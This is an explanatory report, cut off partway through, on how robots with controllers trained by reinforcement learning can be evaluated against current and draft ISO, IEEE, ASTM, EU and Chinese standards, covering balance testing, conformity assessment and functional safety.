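# Evaluation standards for robots trained by reinforcement learning

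## What are robot standards, and how does reinforcement learning train a robot?

Robot standards are published technical rules that makers, buyers and inspectors use to judge whether a robot is fit for a stated job. Reinforcement learning is a way to produce a robot's controller, the program that directs its movements. Engineers let the program try actions, mostly in simulation, score each attempt with a numerical reward, and adjust the program to increase the reward, rather than writing out the movements themselves. Robots trained this way have begun to enter workplaces, but committees wrote most machine standards with programmed behaviour in mind.

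Suppose a plant operator wants to send a four-legged robot of about 50 kg on inspection rounds through corridors where people also walk. In routine tests, its maker gave it a steady push, a random push every two seconds, and a knock lasting a fifth of a second, and the robot stayed on its feet each time. A certifier, who must sign a statement that the robot meets the rules for that job, now has to decide how strongly these results support that statement.

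Passing such tests may not show much. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, ran four of them on a deliberately simple walking controller in simulation and saw no falls in 1,000 trials, but a second program that had learned to choose its pushes made the same controller fall every time. A certifier would therefore want to know how hard the maker pushed the robot, on what floor and at what walking speed, whether the maker tested the version of the controller that will ship, and whether a stumble counts as a failure or only a fall. The certifier would also want to know what happens to a person standing next to the robot when it falls. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, put the average humanoid at 66 kg and warn that one that loses its balance may trap a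 small child or an elderly person underneath. Four legs give a wider stance than two, but a four-legged robot that has to keep balancing to stay up is also a hazard if it stops.

### How the robot learns to walk

The simple controller in that experiment is a useful example because it is about as small as a working controller gets. Many times a second, it receives an *observation* of 48 numbers, which give the commanded speed, the direction of gravity, the motion of the body, the position and speed of the twelve leg joints, and the joint targets from the previous time step. It then outputs an *action*, a new target for each joint, and a conventional feedback loop drives the motors towards those targets. The function that turns observation into action is the *policy*, in this case a neural network with two hidden layers. The network's numerical weights determine how the robot responds to a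 push; it contains no rule of the form "if pushed from the left, step right".

Training sets those weights. After every action the simulator issues a *reward*, a number that goes up when the robot matches the commanded speed and down when, for instance, it strains its motors. A fall ends the attempt. The goal of training, in the account that Shi and colleagues give, is to find the weights θ that make this quantity as large as possible:

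$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \big]$$

J is the total reward that a policy with weights θ collects on average (𝔼 stands for the average). The reward at the first step is r₀, the reward at the next is r₁, and so on. The discount γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the robot makes fifty decisions a second, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%, so training mainly favors actions that earn reward within the next few strides.

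Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize average reward, which matters to a certifier because a high average can hide rare accidents. In an invented example, a cautious policy earns 95 points in every attempt and never falls. A faster policy earns 100 points in most attempts but falls once in a thousand and earns nothing in that attempt. It averages 99.9 points, so it ranks above the cautious policy. Engineers often add a heavy penalty for falling, but they must then decide how many points to deduct, and speed tracking and similar performance terms tend to dominate a walking robot's reward. A high reward is therefore weak evidence about the rare accidents that safety tests are meant to detect.

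Engineers train many simulated copies of a robot at once. This is faster than training on the real robot, avoids damaging a 50 kg machine in repeated falls, and gives the training program information that the real robot cannot sense. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single workstation graphics processor. They trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in twenty, then transferred the policies to the real robot. Because a maker can replace a policy so quickly, certifiers cannot tell which policy a test report describes unless it identifies the exact version.

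Simulators are also imperfect. A real floor may grip less than the modelled one, a motor may lag, or a sensor may drift. The difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the real machine is called the *sim-to-real gap*. The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which randomly varies friction, loads, sensor noise and pushes during training in the hope that real conditions will fall within the simulated ranges. The average in the formula is then taken over these random conditions as well. The ranges the engineers choose are therefore a property of the product, like a crane's rated load. If the policy behaves well outside them, that is due to luck or generalisation, because it has not trained on those conditions. Even within the ranges, it may have had little relevant training, since random draws seldom produce the particular sequence of small disturbances that makes a robot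 fall. Shi and colleagues found weaknesses in policies trained this way.

### When a larger model gives the orders

Many current robots have a second model above the learned controller. A *vision-language-action model* is a network trained on images and text from the web, then adapted to output robot actions, so that a person can tell the robot in ordinary language what to fetch. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, find two designs for humanoids. In the layered design, the large model sends instructions to a whole-body controller. In LeVERB, for example, the upper model outputs compact learned codes, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning turns them into movement. The controller can itself be large. SONIC, for example, has up to 42 million parameters and learned from 700 hours of recorded human motion. The other design has no separate layers, so a system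 such as SENTINEL maps a language instruction and sensor readings of the robot's own body directly to low-level actions, and reinforcement learning only refines the result.

The layered design makes a robot harder to evaluate. The routine push tests above held the walking command at a steady 0.4 m/s. When a larger model issues the commands, they vary, and they may arrive late, because models of this size often run only a few times a second while the body needs control tens of times a second. Tests of the lower layer alone therefore cover only the commands that the testers sent.

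The published scores do not fill this gap. Kadam and Parsa report that LeVERB succeeds in 58.5% of attempts on its own benchmark of over 150 tasks, 7.8 times the rate of a naive layered system. That success rate measures capability, not what the robot did when it failed. Somebody sharing a corridor with the robot would want to know whether it stood still, wandered off or fell in the other 41.5% of attempts.

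### What a standard is, and how it comes to bind anyone

The EU's regulation on standardisation (EUR-Lex, 2024) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated use and that is not compulsory in itself. *What is a standard*, from the British national standards body BSI, describes it more plainly as "an agreed way of doing something".

Buyers, insurers and legislators can give a voluntary standard force by attaching consequences to it. A factory can write the standard into its purchase contract, so that supplying a robot that falls short is a breach of contract. A hospital or a city can make the standard a condition of its tender, and an insurer can ask for a certificate before it covers a site. None of these steps requires a new law, and each can be taken even if the standard is incomplete or badly suited to the robot, which is one reason its contents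 matter. Legislators can also make a standard compulsory or, as in the EU, leave it voluntary and reward its use.

Standards also differ in what they regulate, and a buyer who mixes up the kinds can end up with a certificate that proves much less than it appears to:

- A *test method* fixes how to measure something. For the inspection robot it might prescribe where on the body to push, with what force, for how long, and how to record the outcome. It leaves open what outcome is good enough.
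- A *safety requirement* sets a result that the machine must achieve, such as a greatest permitted force on a person's hand.
- A *process standard* governs the organisation: how the maker assesses risks, controls software versions, investigates accidents. ISO's management-system standards are the familiar case, and ANSI's *ISO management system vs conformity assessment standards* describes their value as a basis for trust that an organisation will meet its objectives.

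An excellent process does not guarantee that a maker's robot will stay upright, and a robot can complete a test method before anyone has decided what results are acceptable. Prather and Keller propose that, for humanoids, ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. They rightly add that the three must develop together, since a threshold cannot be applied without an agreed way to measure against it.

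In *Establishing Standards for Embodied AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Shaoshan Liu proposes a more ambitious plan for *embodied AI*, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. He argues that the field lacks a comprehensive framework and sketches one with four levels: components, whole systems, usage scenarios, and groups of cooperating robots. He would also combine a system's safety, reliability, performance and usability into a single score to help buyers compare products. The scenario level is a good idea, because the same humanoid may work in a factory and in a home. The single score looks like a mistake for safety purposes, because pleasant controls could offset a poor record of falls.

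### Who writes the standards, and who checks

The organisations that matter for robots are these:

- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes international standards in most fields, robotics included.
- IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does the same for electrical and electronic equipment, and publishes some standards jointly with ISO.
- IEEE is a professional association of electrical and electronics engineers that also runs its own standards programme.
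- ASTM International began in the United States and is known above all for test methods.
- CEN and CENELEC write European standards, CENELEC for the electrotechnical sector and CEN for most others; a third body, ETSI, handles telecommunications.
- National bodies such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States represent their countries in the international organisations.

CEN's *The 'New Approach'* explains that the national bodies in Europe must also turn each harmonised European standard into an identical national one. A maker can therefore work from the same text in every member state.

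Checking a robot against a standard is called *conformity assessment*. ISO writes standards but does not do this checking, and its *Conformity assessment* directs anyone who wants a certificate to an outside certification body. Depending on the case, the maker checks the robot and signs for the result, or an independent laboratory or certifier does. ISO does publish standards for the competence and impartiality of laboratories and certification bodies. These can be used to establish that a laboratory is honest and calibrates its force gauges, but if no test method exists for pushing a walking robot, they do not supply one.

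### Harmonised standards

European product laws state the results they require in general terms, called *essential requirements*, and leave most of the technical detail to standards. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, describes this division for machinery in its summary *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. A standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI produces at the European Commission's request to support such a law is called a *harmonised standard*. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards have this status, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile* (2026).

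Under Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation (text on EUR-Lex), a machine built to a harmonised standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means the law presumes that it meets the essential requirements the standard covers. This applies once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. A maker can take another route but must then prove that the product meets the requirements, according to EU-OSHA's *European standards*. The difference can be large for a small company, which without the standard would have to persuade an authority that its own tests were the right ones.

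The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, cautions in *Presumption of conformity* that publication in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect. For example, a walking robot could meet every clause of a listed electrical safety standard and still gain no presumption about its balance.

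Harmonised standards also affect who does the checking. The Machinery Regulation has three routes, and they depend on Annex I, its list of machine categories that call for special treatment:

| Category of machine | Who checks conformity |
|---|---|
| In Part A of Annex I | An outside body must take part |
| In Part B of Annex I | The maker alone, if it builds to harmonised standards (or the Commission's substitute for them) that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise an outside body |
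| Not in Annex I | The maker alone |

The outside body, called a *notified body* in the EU, may examine a specimen of the design, approve and monitor the maker's quality system, or verify each unit. On every route, the maker signs the declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it. Without a standard, the maker of a Part B machine loses the option of checking its own product. A maker outside Annex I keeps that option either way, which may be more worrying, because without a standard it chooses both the test and the pass mark. According to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the regulation generally applies from 20 January 2027; until then, the older machinery directive remains in force.

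The Commission may write *common specifications*, which carry the same presumption, if the standards bodies decline its request, miss the deadline or deliver work that does not meet the request, and no suitable standard is expected soon. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a wider reform. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the plan would clarify the use of common specifications and let manufacturers use interim outputs to support conformity. Parliament and the member states have yet to consider it.

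### The six elements of an evaluation requirement

Contracts, laws and certificates all depend on individual clauses. An *evaluation requirement* is a clause that someone can carry out to get an answer, and it needs six elements. The following example is for a wheeled delivery robot and covers braking, which is simpler than balance. The requirement and its numbers are invented.

| Element | What it settles | Braking example |
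|---|---|---|
| Property | What the robot must do | Stop before it reaches a person in its path |
| Conditions | The circumstances of the test | 1.5 m/s, full load of 100 kg, dry and level concrete |
| Procedure | What the testers do | Send a stop signal as the robot's front edge crosses a marked line; repeat 20 times |
| Measure | The quantity they record | Distance from the line to the front edge once the robot is at rest |
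| Threshold | The result that counts as a pass | At most 1.2 m in every run |
| Evidence | What the maker must keep | All 20 distances, load and floor records, calibration of the instruments, software version |

Without the threshold, a requirement is only a test method. Without the evidence, nobody can later establish whether a robot that injured someone was running the software that passed the test. The threshold also needs a justification. A limit of 1.2 m makes sense only if the robot reliably detects a person from farther away than that, so it depends on a second requirement for the sensors, with its own six elements.

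The conditions deserve the most suspicion. Stopping distance follows a school formula,

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where v is the speed, t_r the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the robot stops in 1.05 m and passes. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration it needs 1.8 m. The same machine fails by a wide margin, and the certificate for dry concrete remains perfectly true.

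Braking distance grows with speed and shrinks with grip, so testers can try the brakes at the highest speed, with the full load and on the slipperiest floor in the robot's *operating domain* (the stated places, tasks and conditions of its work). If the brakes pass there, they will also pass in milder conditions. Nobody has a similar formula for how a learned walking policy responds to a push. One of the four routine tests that Shi and colleagues ran always used the strongest push allowed, in random directions, and it too produced no falls.

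## What do current robot standards ask of a learned controller?

The certifier of the four-legged inspection robot would first need a safety standard that covers legged robots in industrial plants, and as of late 2026 ISO has not published one. BSI describes the gaps in existing standards on its page about the proposal for a new one. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, covers the robots and their integration into a work cell but not the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial workplaces.

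The usual stopgap is to borrow clauses from the most closely related standards. Prather and Keller accept this as common practice but warn against picking individual clauses out of safety standards, because a clause can depend on assumptions about the kind of machine it was written for. For a robot that has to balance, those assumptions cause more trouble than the lack of clauses on machine learning.

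### Industrial arms and service robots

ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is the third edition of the standard for industrial robots and replaces the 2011 edition. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult. One binding annex sets out how to measure stopping time and distance. Another sets out how to measure the greatest force that a robot in Class I, one of two classes new to this edition, can exert. Other clauses cover speed monitoring, loss of power, unexpected start-up, cybersecurity and the required performance of safety functions.

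The contents list has no heading for AI or learning, but this may not matter much for an arm bolted to the floor. Stopping distance is the same quantity whether a person programmed the movement or a network learned it. An arm that learned to sort parcels by reinforcement learning could meet the same limits as a programmed one if the monitor enforcing them works independently of the policy. The policy can then behave oddly inside the limits without hurting anyone, because the monitor can always stop the arm and the arm is safe once it stops.

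Prather and Keller point out that ISO's specialised robot standards implicitly assume that the base is fixed or stands stably by itself. An arm is conventionally made safe by locking all its joints and cutting the power, but a balancing robot, such as a humanoid in mid-stride, may fall over if stopped this way.

The same assumption affects the rules for robots that share a space with people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 took most of these rules from an older specification, ISO/TS 15066, which offers two main methods. With *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. With *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch a person, but the force must stay below the level at which pain begins.

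To adapt the separation method to a humanoid, Prather and Keller sketch a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended according to how fast its body is moving. When somebody enters the zone, the robot would plant both feet and take a pose from which it would fall away from the person. They offer this as an illustration, not a proposed rule. The average humanoid in their data is 163 cm tall, so nobody could walk past it in a corridor two metres wide without entering the zone.

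Standards for force limiting are less developed. The published limits apply to single arms deliberately collaborating with a person, and Prather and Keller describe the corresponding limits for humanoids as completely unknown. The published limits also generally do not cover accidental contact with a bystander, which is more likely than deliberate collaboration in a corridor.

ISO also drops the term "collaborative robot" in the new edition, reasoning that only an application, not a robot by itself, can be developed and validated as collaborative. This principle is useful for learned controllers too, because passing tests on the flat floor of one warehouse does not validate a policy for a loading ramp in another.

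ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, would cover the inspection robot if it patrolled a hospital instead of a factory. The 2014 edition remains in force. It requires designers to minimise overturning, falling and excessive leaning, and it refers to two wheelchair standards for stability. Prather and Keller note that the tests in those standards do not address a robot that balances itself or moves its points of support, which a legged robot does with every step.

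The draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), comes closer to the problem. National bodies voted on it between August and November 2024. It has separate headings for instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision, and another for stability control. It also has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions, with a subclause on verifying and validating them. A learned policy could plausibly come under both the stability headings and this clause. The annexes include example evaluation methods for braking distance and for robots that board lifts, but none for balance.

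An annex to the draft sets out how it relates to the essential requirements of the EU Machinery Regulation, so makers of service robots could gain a presumption of conformity from the finished standard if the Official Journal lists it. DPS's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a catalogue entry from Albania's standards body, dates the final draft to 24 July 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still gave its status as "in the approval phase" in June 2026.

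Other standards allow legged robots but require little of them. ANSI/RIA R15.08-1, a US standard for industrial mobile robots, is the only safety standard Prather and Keller found whose scope does not exclude active balancing. It requires stable operation during travel and gives some methods of checking it, but those methods cover only loads that are too heavy or held too far out. IEC 63310, for robots that assist people in daily life, recommends that robots moving by means other than wheels be able to finish their intended tasks, but this does not rule out a robot falling on someone afterwards.

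### Drafts for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is intended to fill the gap that BSI describes. It applies to robots with *actively controlled stability*, which it defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These can include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots with any number of arms.

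Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, explains in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* why the committee grouped robots by whether they may fall when the power fails. The industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. The committee's criterion seems right because the hazard comes from the need to balance, and a robot with a head and hands on a broad wheeled base may not have that hazard.

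The draft would finally cover the inspection robot, but it leaves out the hazards of explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites, underground work and extreme climates. Operators would particularly like to send a machine instead of a person into these settings. At a refinery, for example, the standard could cover the robot's balance, but the maker would need other rules for the risk that a spark ignites gas. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely by remote, and any use in places open to the public.

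ISO listed the document as a committee draft in June 2026, with consultation open, so its requirements can still change. The working group aims to publish it around May 2028. According to the public summary, the document will deal with all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, but the summary doesn't specify a balance test or a pass mark. A second part, on integrating such robots into applications, is to follow.

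ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, was still a second working draft in June 2026, and its comment period had closed. It is a *type-B* standard, which sets rules common to many machines. A *type-C* standard such as ISO 10218 covers one kind of machine and takes precedence where the two differ. The draft would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, but it excludes the industrial robots covered by ISO 10218 and the service robots covered by ISO 13482. It would therefore apply directly to robots that neither standard covers.

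The public summary of ISO 25874 does not mention learning either, but a general standard would be a sensible place for a clause on learned controllers. A factory arm and a hospital robot can both run a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and many questions about that training, such as which version of the policy the maker tested, are the same for both.

### Tests of walking and balance

A safety standard that required a robot to withstand a push would need to refer to a test method. A test method for walking has existed since July 2026, when ISO published ISO 18646-5, *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots*. It describes how to specify and evaluate the locomotion of legged robots. Buyers can use its tests for acceptance checks, and manufacturers can use them for qualification.

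Chinese experts led the development of what *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (李, 2026), a report for China's state television, calls the world's first international standard for legged robots. The standard covers stairs, slopes and obstacles as well as level ground, because a robot that walks well on flat ground may do badly elsewhere. According to 李, it also considers perception, interaction and decision-making, so that the result reflects whether a robot can complete a task such as a search or an inspection round.

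ISO states that *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* is "not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements", so a certifier should not treat a good result as proof that a robot is safe. The final draft also left open which kinds of performance to test on a given type of robot. Under that wording, a maker whose robot climbs slopes well but stairs badly could report only the slope results. A buyer can prevent this by naming the required tests in the purchase contract.

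ASTM's subcommittee on legged robots, F45.06, was working on performance tests when Prather and Keller finished their report in September 2025. At that time, no standards body had published a test method specifically for humanoids. Another ASTM subcommittee, E54.09, has published more than twenty test methods for response robots, the machines that emergency services send into dangerous places. Many prescribe an obstacle course or a task whatever way the robot moves, and testers already use them regularly on four-legged robots. They are probably the most practical tests that the inspection robot's maker could borrow today.

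Researchers have developed many more tests than standards committees have adopted. EUROBench, a five-year European project involving many institutions, aimed to build a common framework for benchmarking robots, and its sub-projects developed tests of skills ranging from balance to whole-body manipulation. None of the academic humanoid benchmarks that Prather and Keller reviewed had become a metric, test method or recommended practice in a standard.

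Their study group therefore proposed a set of tests itself. It takes as its example a humanoid that picks up, carries and puts down loads in an ordinary industrial setting:

| Proposed test | What happens in the test | Examples of what testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | The robot holds a pose on flat, sloping or uneven ground while testers push and pull it | Greatest disturbance force, sway angle, time to recover |
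| Dynamic walking | It walks over varied terrain and around obstacles | Speed, variation in its steps, stumbles and falls |
| Load carrying | It carries loads of different weight, size and centre of mass | Greatest load, stability margin, rate of falls |
| Manipulation | It picks, places or assembles objects while keeping its balance | Accuracy, time taken, stability margin |
| Fall recovery | Testers destabilise it or make it fall | Recovery rate and time, impact forces, final pose |
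| Human interaction | It hands over an object or guides a person | Contact forces, stability margin, ratings of comfort and safety |

These tests would be a large improvement on the push tests that the inspection robot's maker ran. The fall test is especially useful because it records how hard the robot hits the ground and its final pose, which a count of falls does not. This information would help in assessing the danger to a bystander.

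The static balance test comes closest to testing the robot's limits, since testers could raise the force until the robot falls. But they would vary only the size of the push, leaving its timing and pattern to habit or chance. The simple controller that Shi and colleagues tested might have looked very good in a table of greatest disturbance forces, although learned pushes made it fall every time.

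Prather and Keller acknowledge that testing by task is limited, because the possible combinations of task, floor and disturbance far outnumber the test methods anyone could write. They also note that nobody has proved that a humanoid that does well on predefined tests will do well in a real workplace, where it performs several tasks at once. They let the pass marks depend on the user and the application. For instance, a robot for public places might need better balance than a factory robot but less precise hands.

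For work that no test anticipated, they would like measures of stability that apply to any movement. One candidate is the *capture point*, the spot on the ground where a robot would have to place its foot to come to rest. In the standard simplified model, which treats the robot as a single mass at constant height z above a level floor, the capture point is

$$\xi = x + v\sqrt{\frac{z}{g}}$$

where x is the position of the mass along the ground, v its speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Take a humanoid whose mass sits 0.9 m above the floor. At 0.5 m/s, it has to step about 15 cm ahead of its centre of mass to stop. If a shove raises its speed to 1.5 m/s, the distance grows to about 45 cm. A standard could require the capture point to stay within reach of the next step.

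Such a rule is attractive because it would not depend on the task. Prather and Keller consider constraints of this kind necessary for stability, but not a measure of how stable the robot is. They want measures that predict the robot's next movements as well as describe its present one. A learned policy's movements are harder to predict than those of a controller that calculates a plan several steps ahead. The formula gives the place where a step would prevent a fall, but not whether the policy will put a foot there, which normally has to be established by testing.

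### China's numerical thresholds

China has gone furthest in specifying pass marks. Its benchmarking standard for embodied AI took effect in June 2026, and in October it approved its first six national standards for humanoids. According to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), one sets general rules, four cover how a humanoid perceives its surroundings, plans, moves and carries out tasks, and the last covers platforms for testing in simulation. They take effect on 1 April 2027. The technical requirements form the GB/T 48317 series. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, so the pass marks are not compulsory in themselves.

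The newspaper Beijing Daily interviewed E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing humanoid innovation centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives these figures:

| Property | Figure in the standards |
|---|---|
| Walking speed | Greatest stable speed of at least 1 m/s, on level ground and without a load |
| Speed near people | Advised maximum of 0.5 m/s |
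| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | Success rate of at least 90% |
| Grasping deformable or fragile objects | Success rate of at least 85% |
| Moving heavy objects | Should manage 15 kg or more |
| Extracting and combining information | Accuracy of at least 95% |
| Sensing its own body | At least 200 updates a second |
| Calculating whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds per cycle |
| Controlling the joints | Should take at most 1 millisecond per cycle |

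The grasping figures are averages, so they do not show how the failures are distributed. Suppose that testers give a robot ten kinds of object, ten times each. A robot that drops each kind once scores 90%, and so does a robot that handles nine kinds perfectly but drops the tenth every time. If the tenth is a glass bottle of solvent, the second robot is much more dangerous despite having the same success rate.

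The walking speed is a nominal capability, meaning that the robot can reach it in good conditions, on level ground and with no load. A learned policy might easily manage 1 m/s in those conditions but lose its footing at 0.5 m/s on a wet ramp while carrying a box.

北京日报 calls the limit of 0.5 m/s near people a red line for safety, although the same article describes it as an advised maximum. A low speed reduces the harm from walking into somebody and gives the robot and the person more time to react, but it does little about falls. A 66 kg humanoid, the average in the IEEE group's data, carries about 8 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m as it topples, the fall releases about 520 joules, more than sixty times as much. A speed limit therefore cannot remove the hazard of a humanoid losing its balance next to a person, even if the robot is standing still.

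The timing figures apply to the system that runs the policy. E Lei explains that a humanoid updated fewer than 200 times a second hardly moves, or moves too awkwardly to work. A policy that makes fifty decisions a second just fits the 20-millisecond cycle, whatever it has learned. A certifier can use these figures to reject a system that is too slow, but not to check whether a fast one will choose the right step.

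The standard for simulation platforms may prove the most important of the six for learned controllers. Beijing Daily compares such a platform to a virtual examination hall, where companies face the same scenarios under the same rules and can compare results obtained at different times. Simulation is also the cheapest way to run very large numbers of trials. But if makers know the scenarios in advance, they can train on them, and reinforcement learning is very good at raising scores on conditions used in training. A platform would give better evidence if some scenarios stayed secret, or if testers could search for new ones that the particular robot handles badly.

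Neither Beijing Daily nor Gasgoo mentions such a search, or any other test for a robot's worst case. E Lei describes the figures as a minimum, which the drafters arrived at through repeated talks with leading manufacturers, start-ups and users. Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi Robotics were among the companies that helped draft the perception part. Makers know best what current robots can do, so a minimum they helped set should exclude machines that cannot do the work at all. But it is much weaker evidence about how often, or how badly, a machine that meets it will fail.

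### Standards for testing AI

The documents closest to an active search for failures come from outside robotics. The 24029 series, from the joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence (JTC 1/SC 42), covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, is an overview. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which can prove that a property holds for every input within a stated range. These methods are not specific to reinforcement learning, but they can in principle apply to a learned policy because it is usually a neural network.

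For the simple walking controller, such a proof might establish that a small error in any of its 48 inputs never changes a joint target by more than a few degrees. That would be stronger evidence than any number of random trials, because it would cover every input in the range. It would not establish that the robot stays on its feet, because a fall develops over many decisions and depends on the body, the motors and the floor, which a proof about a single decision does not include. To cover falls, the proof would need a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, and its reliability would depend on how accurate that model was.

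The committee's 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems and includes a part on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The inspection robot's routine tests lacked something very close to this. The series addresses AI systems in general, so a robotics committee would still have to set limits for a walking robot on the pushes testers can use and the number of attempts they get.

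The table compares the documents. "Actively sought" means testers look for the conditions in which the robot fails, instead of recording its results in conditions chosen beforehand.

| Document | Latest known stage | What makers or testers measure | Are failures actively sought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1, industrial robots | Published February 2025 | Stopping time and distance; greatest force for Class I robots | No heading for such a search |
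| ISO 13482 revision, service robots | Final draft, in approval in June 2026 | Braking distance, among the examples; headings on stability and autonomous decisions | No heading for such a search |
| ISO 25785-1, balancing industrial robots | Committee draft, June 2026 | No measurement named in the public summary | Not mentioned in the summary |
| ISO 25874, common robot requirements | Second working draft, June 2026 | No measurement named in the public summary | Not mentioned in the summary |
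| ISO 18646-5, legged locomotion | Published July 2026 | Performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles | None reported; not meant for validating safety |
| IEEE study group's six tests | Proposal, September 2025 | Disturbance forces, falls, recovery, contact forces | In part: testers push the robot and make it fall, but do not search for the worst pattern |
| ASTM F45.06, legged robots | Test methods in preparation, September 2025 | Performance of legged robots | Not settled |
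| China's six humanoid standards | Approved October 2026, in force 1 April 2027 | Success rates, speeds, loads, timing | None reported |
| ISO/IEC 24029, neural networks | Parts 1 and 2 published | Robustness of a network's output | Formal methods can cover every input in a range, but for the network alone |
| ISO/IEC 42119, AI testing | Series in several parts | AI systems in general | Yes, in the red-teaming part, though not specifically for robots |

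## Why do established machine-safety methods fit learned controllers badly?

Few robot standards call for a search for failures, partly because machine safety developed around a different problem, parts that break. The discipline that deals with this problem, *functional safety*, covers the protective parts of a machine's control system and grades them by how rarely they fail in a way that leaves people unprotected.

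### From a hazard to a failure rate

For a robot arm that moves parts inside a fenced cell, an engineer begins with a risk assessment, using ISO 12100 as the general guide. The engineer might find that the arm could crush a worker who reaches in through an opening. Closing the opening would remove the hazard. If parts have to pass through it, the engineer adds a *safety function*, which detects the hazard and brings the machine to a *safe state*, where it cannot hurt anyone.

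A light curtain is a familiar example. When a hand interrupts one of a row of infrared beams across the opening, a logic unit detects the break, relays cut power to the robot arm, and brakes hold its joints.

The engineer must then show that this chain is reliable enough. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). ISO 13849, for machinery, uses *performance levels* (PL). Prather and Keller explain that both scales are defined by bands of the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the safety function unable to act. A relay that sticks closed is a dangerous failure, but a dead infrared lamp is not, because the arm stops when the beam is lost.

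| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | None |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | SIL 1 |
| d | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million | SIL 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in ten million | SIL 3 |

ISO 10218 typically requires performance level d (PL d) for the safety functions that guard against an industrial robot's greatest risks. The lowest reliability PL d allows is an average of one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 arms that each work 4,000 hours a year could have four such failures a year. A failure injures someone only if a person reaches into the cell before the fault is found.

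To find the level of the whole chain, the engineer adds up the rates of its parts:

$$\text{PFH} = \text{PFH}_{\text{curtain}} + \text{PFH}_{\text{logic}} + \text{PFH}_{\text{relay}}$$

PFH is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Suppose that the curtain and the logic together contribute 0.03 in a million, and that the relay sticks closed twice in a million hours. The total is 2.03 in a million, which is only PL c. If the engineer adds a monitor that catches nine out of ten stuck relays and keeps the arm stopped until someone replaces them, the total drops to 0.23 in a million, inside the band for PL d. (ISO 13849 also has rules about the structure of the circuit, which this sketch leaves out.)

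The method works for a light curtain because manufacturers can measure how often relays and beams fail from large numbers of identical parts. It also helps that a stop has the same result whatever the arm was doing. ISO 13855 gives a way to calculate the minimum distance between the curtain and the arm from the time the arm takes to stop.

This arithmetic does not apply to programming mistakes. A relay wears out at random, but a coding error is present from the first day and gives the same wrong output whenever the same inputs recur. Engineers call such failures *systematic*. Functional-safety standards pair each band with measures to avoid or control them, such as careful specification, review and testing. The errors of a learned policy with fixed weights are also systematic, so the case for its safety depends almost entirely on measures designed for programs that people write.

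### A robot that cannot simply stop

Cutting power makes a robot arm safe, but it can topple a balancing robot. A humanoid modeled as a point mass on a stiff 0.9 m leg, leaning by 5° when the power is cut, reaches the floor about 1.1 seconds later.

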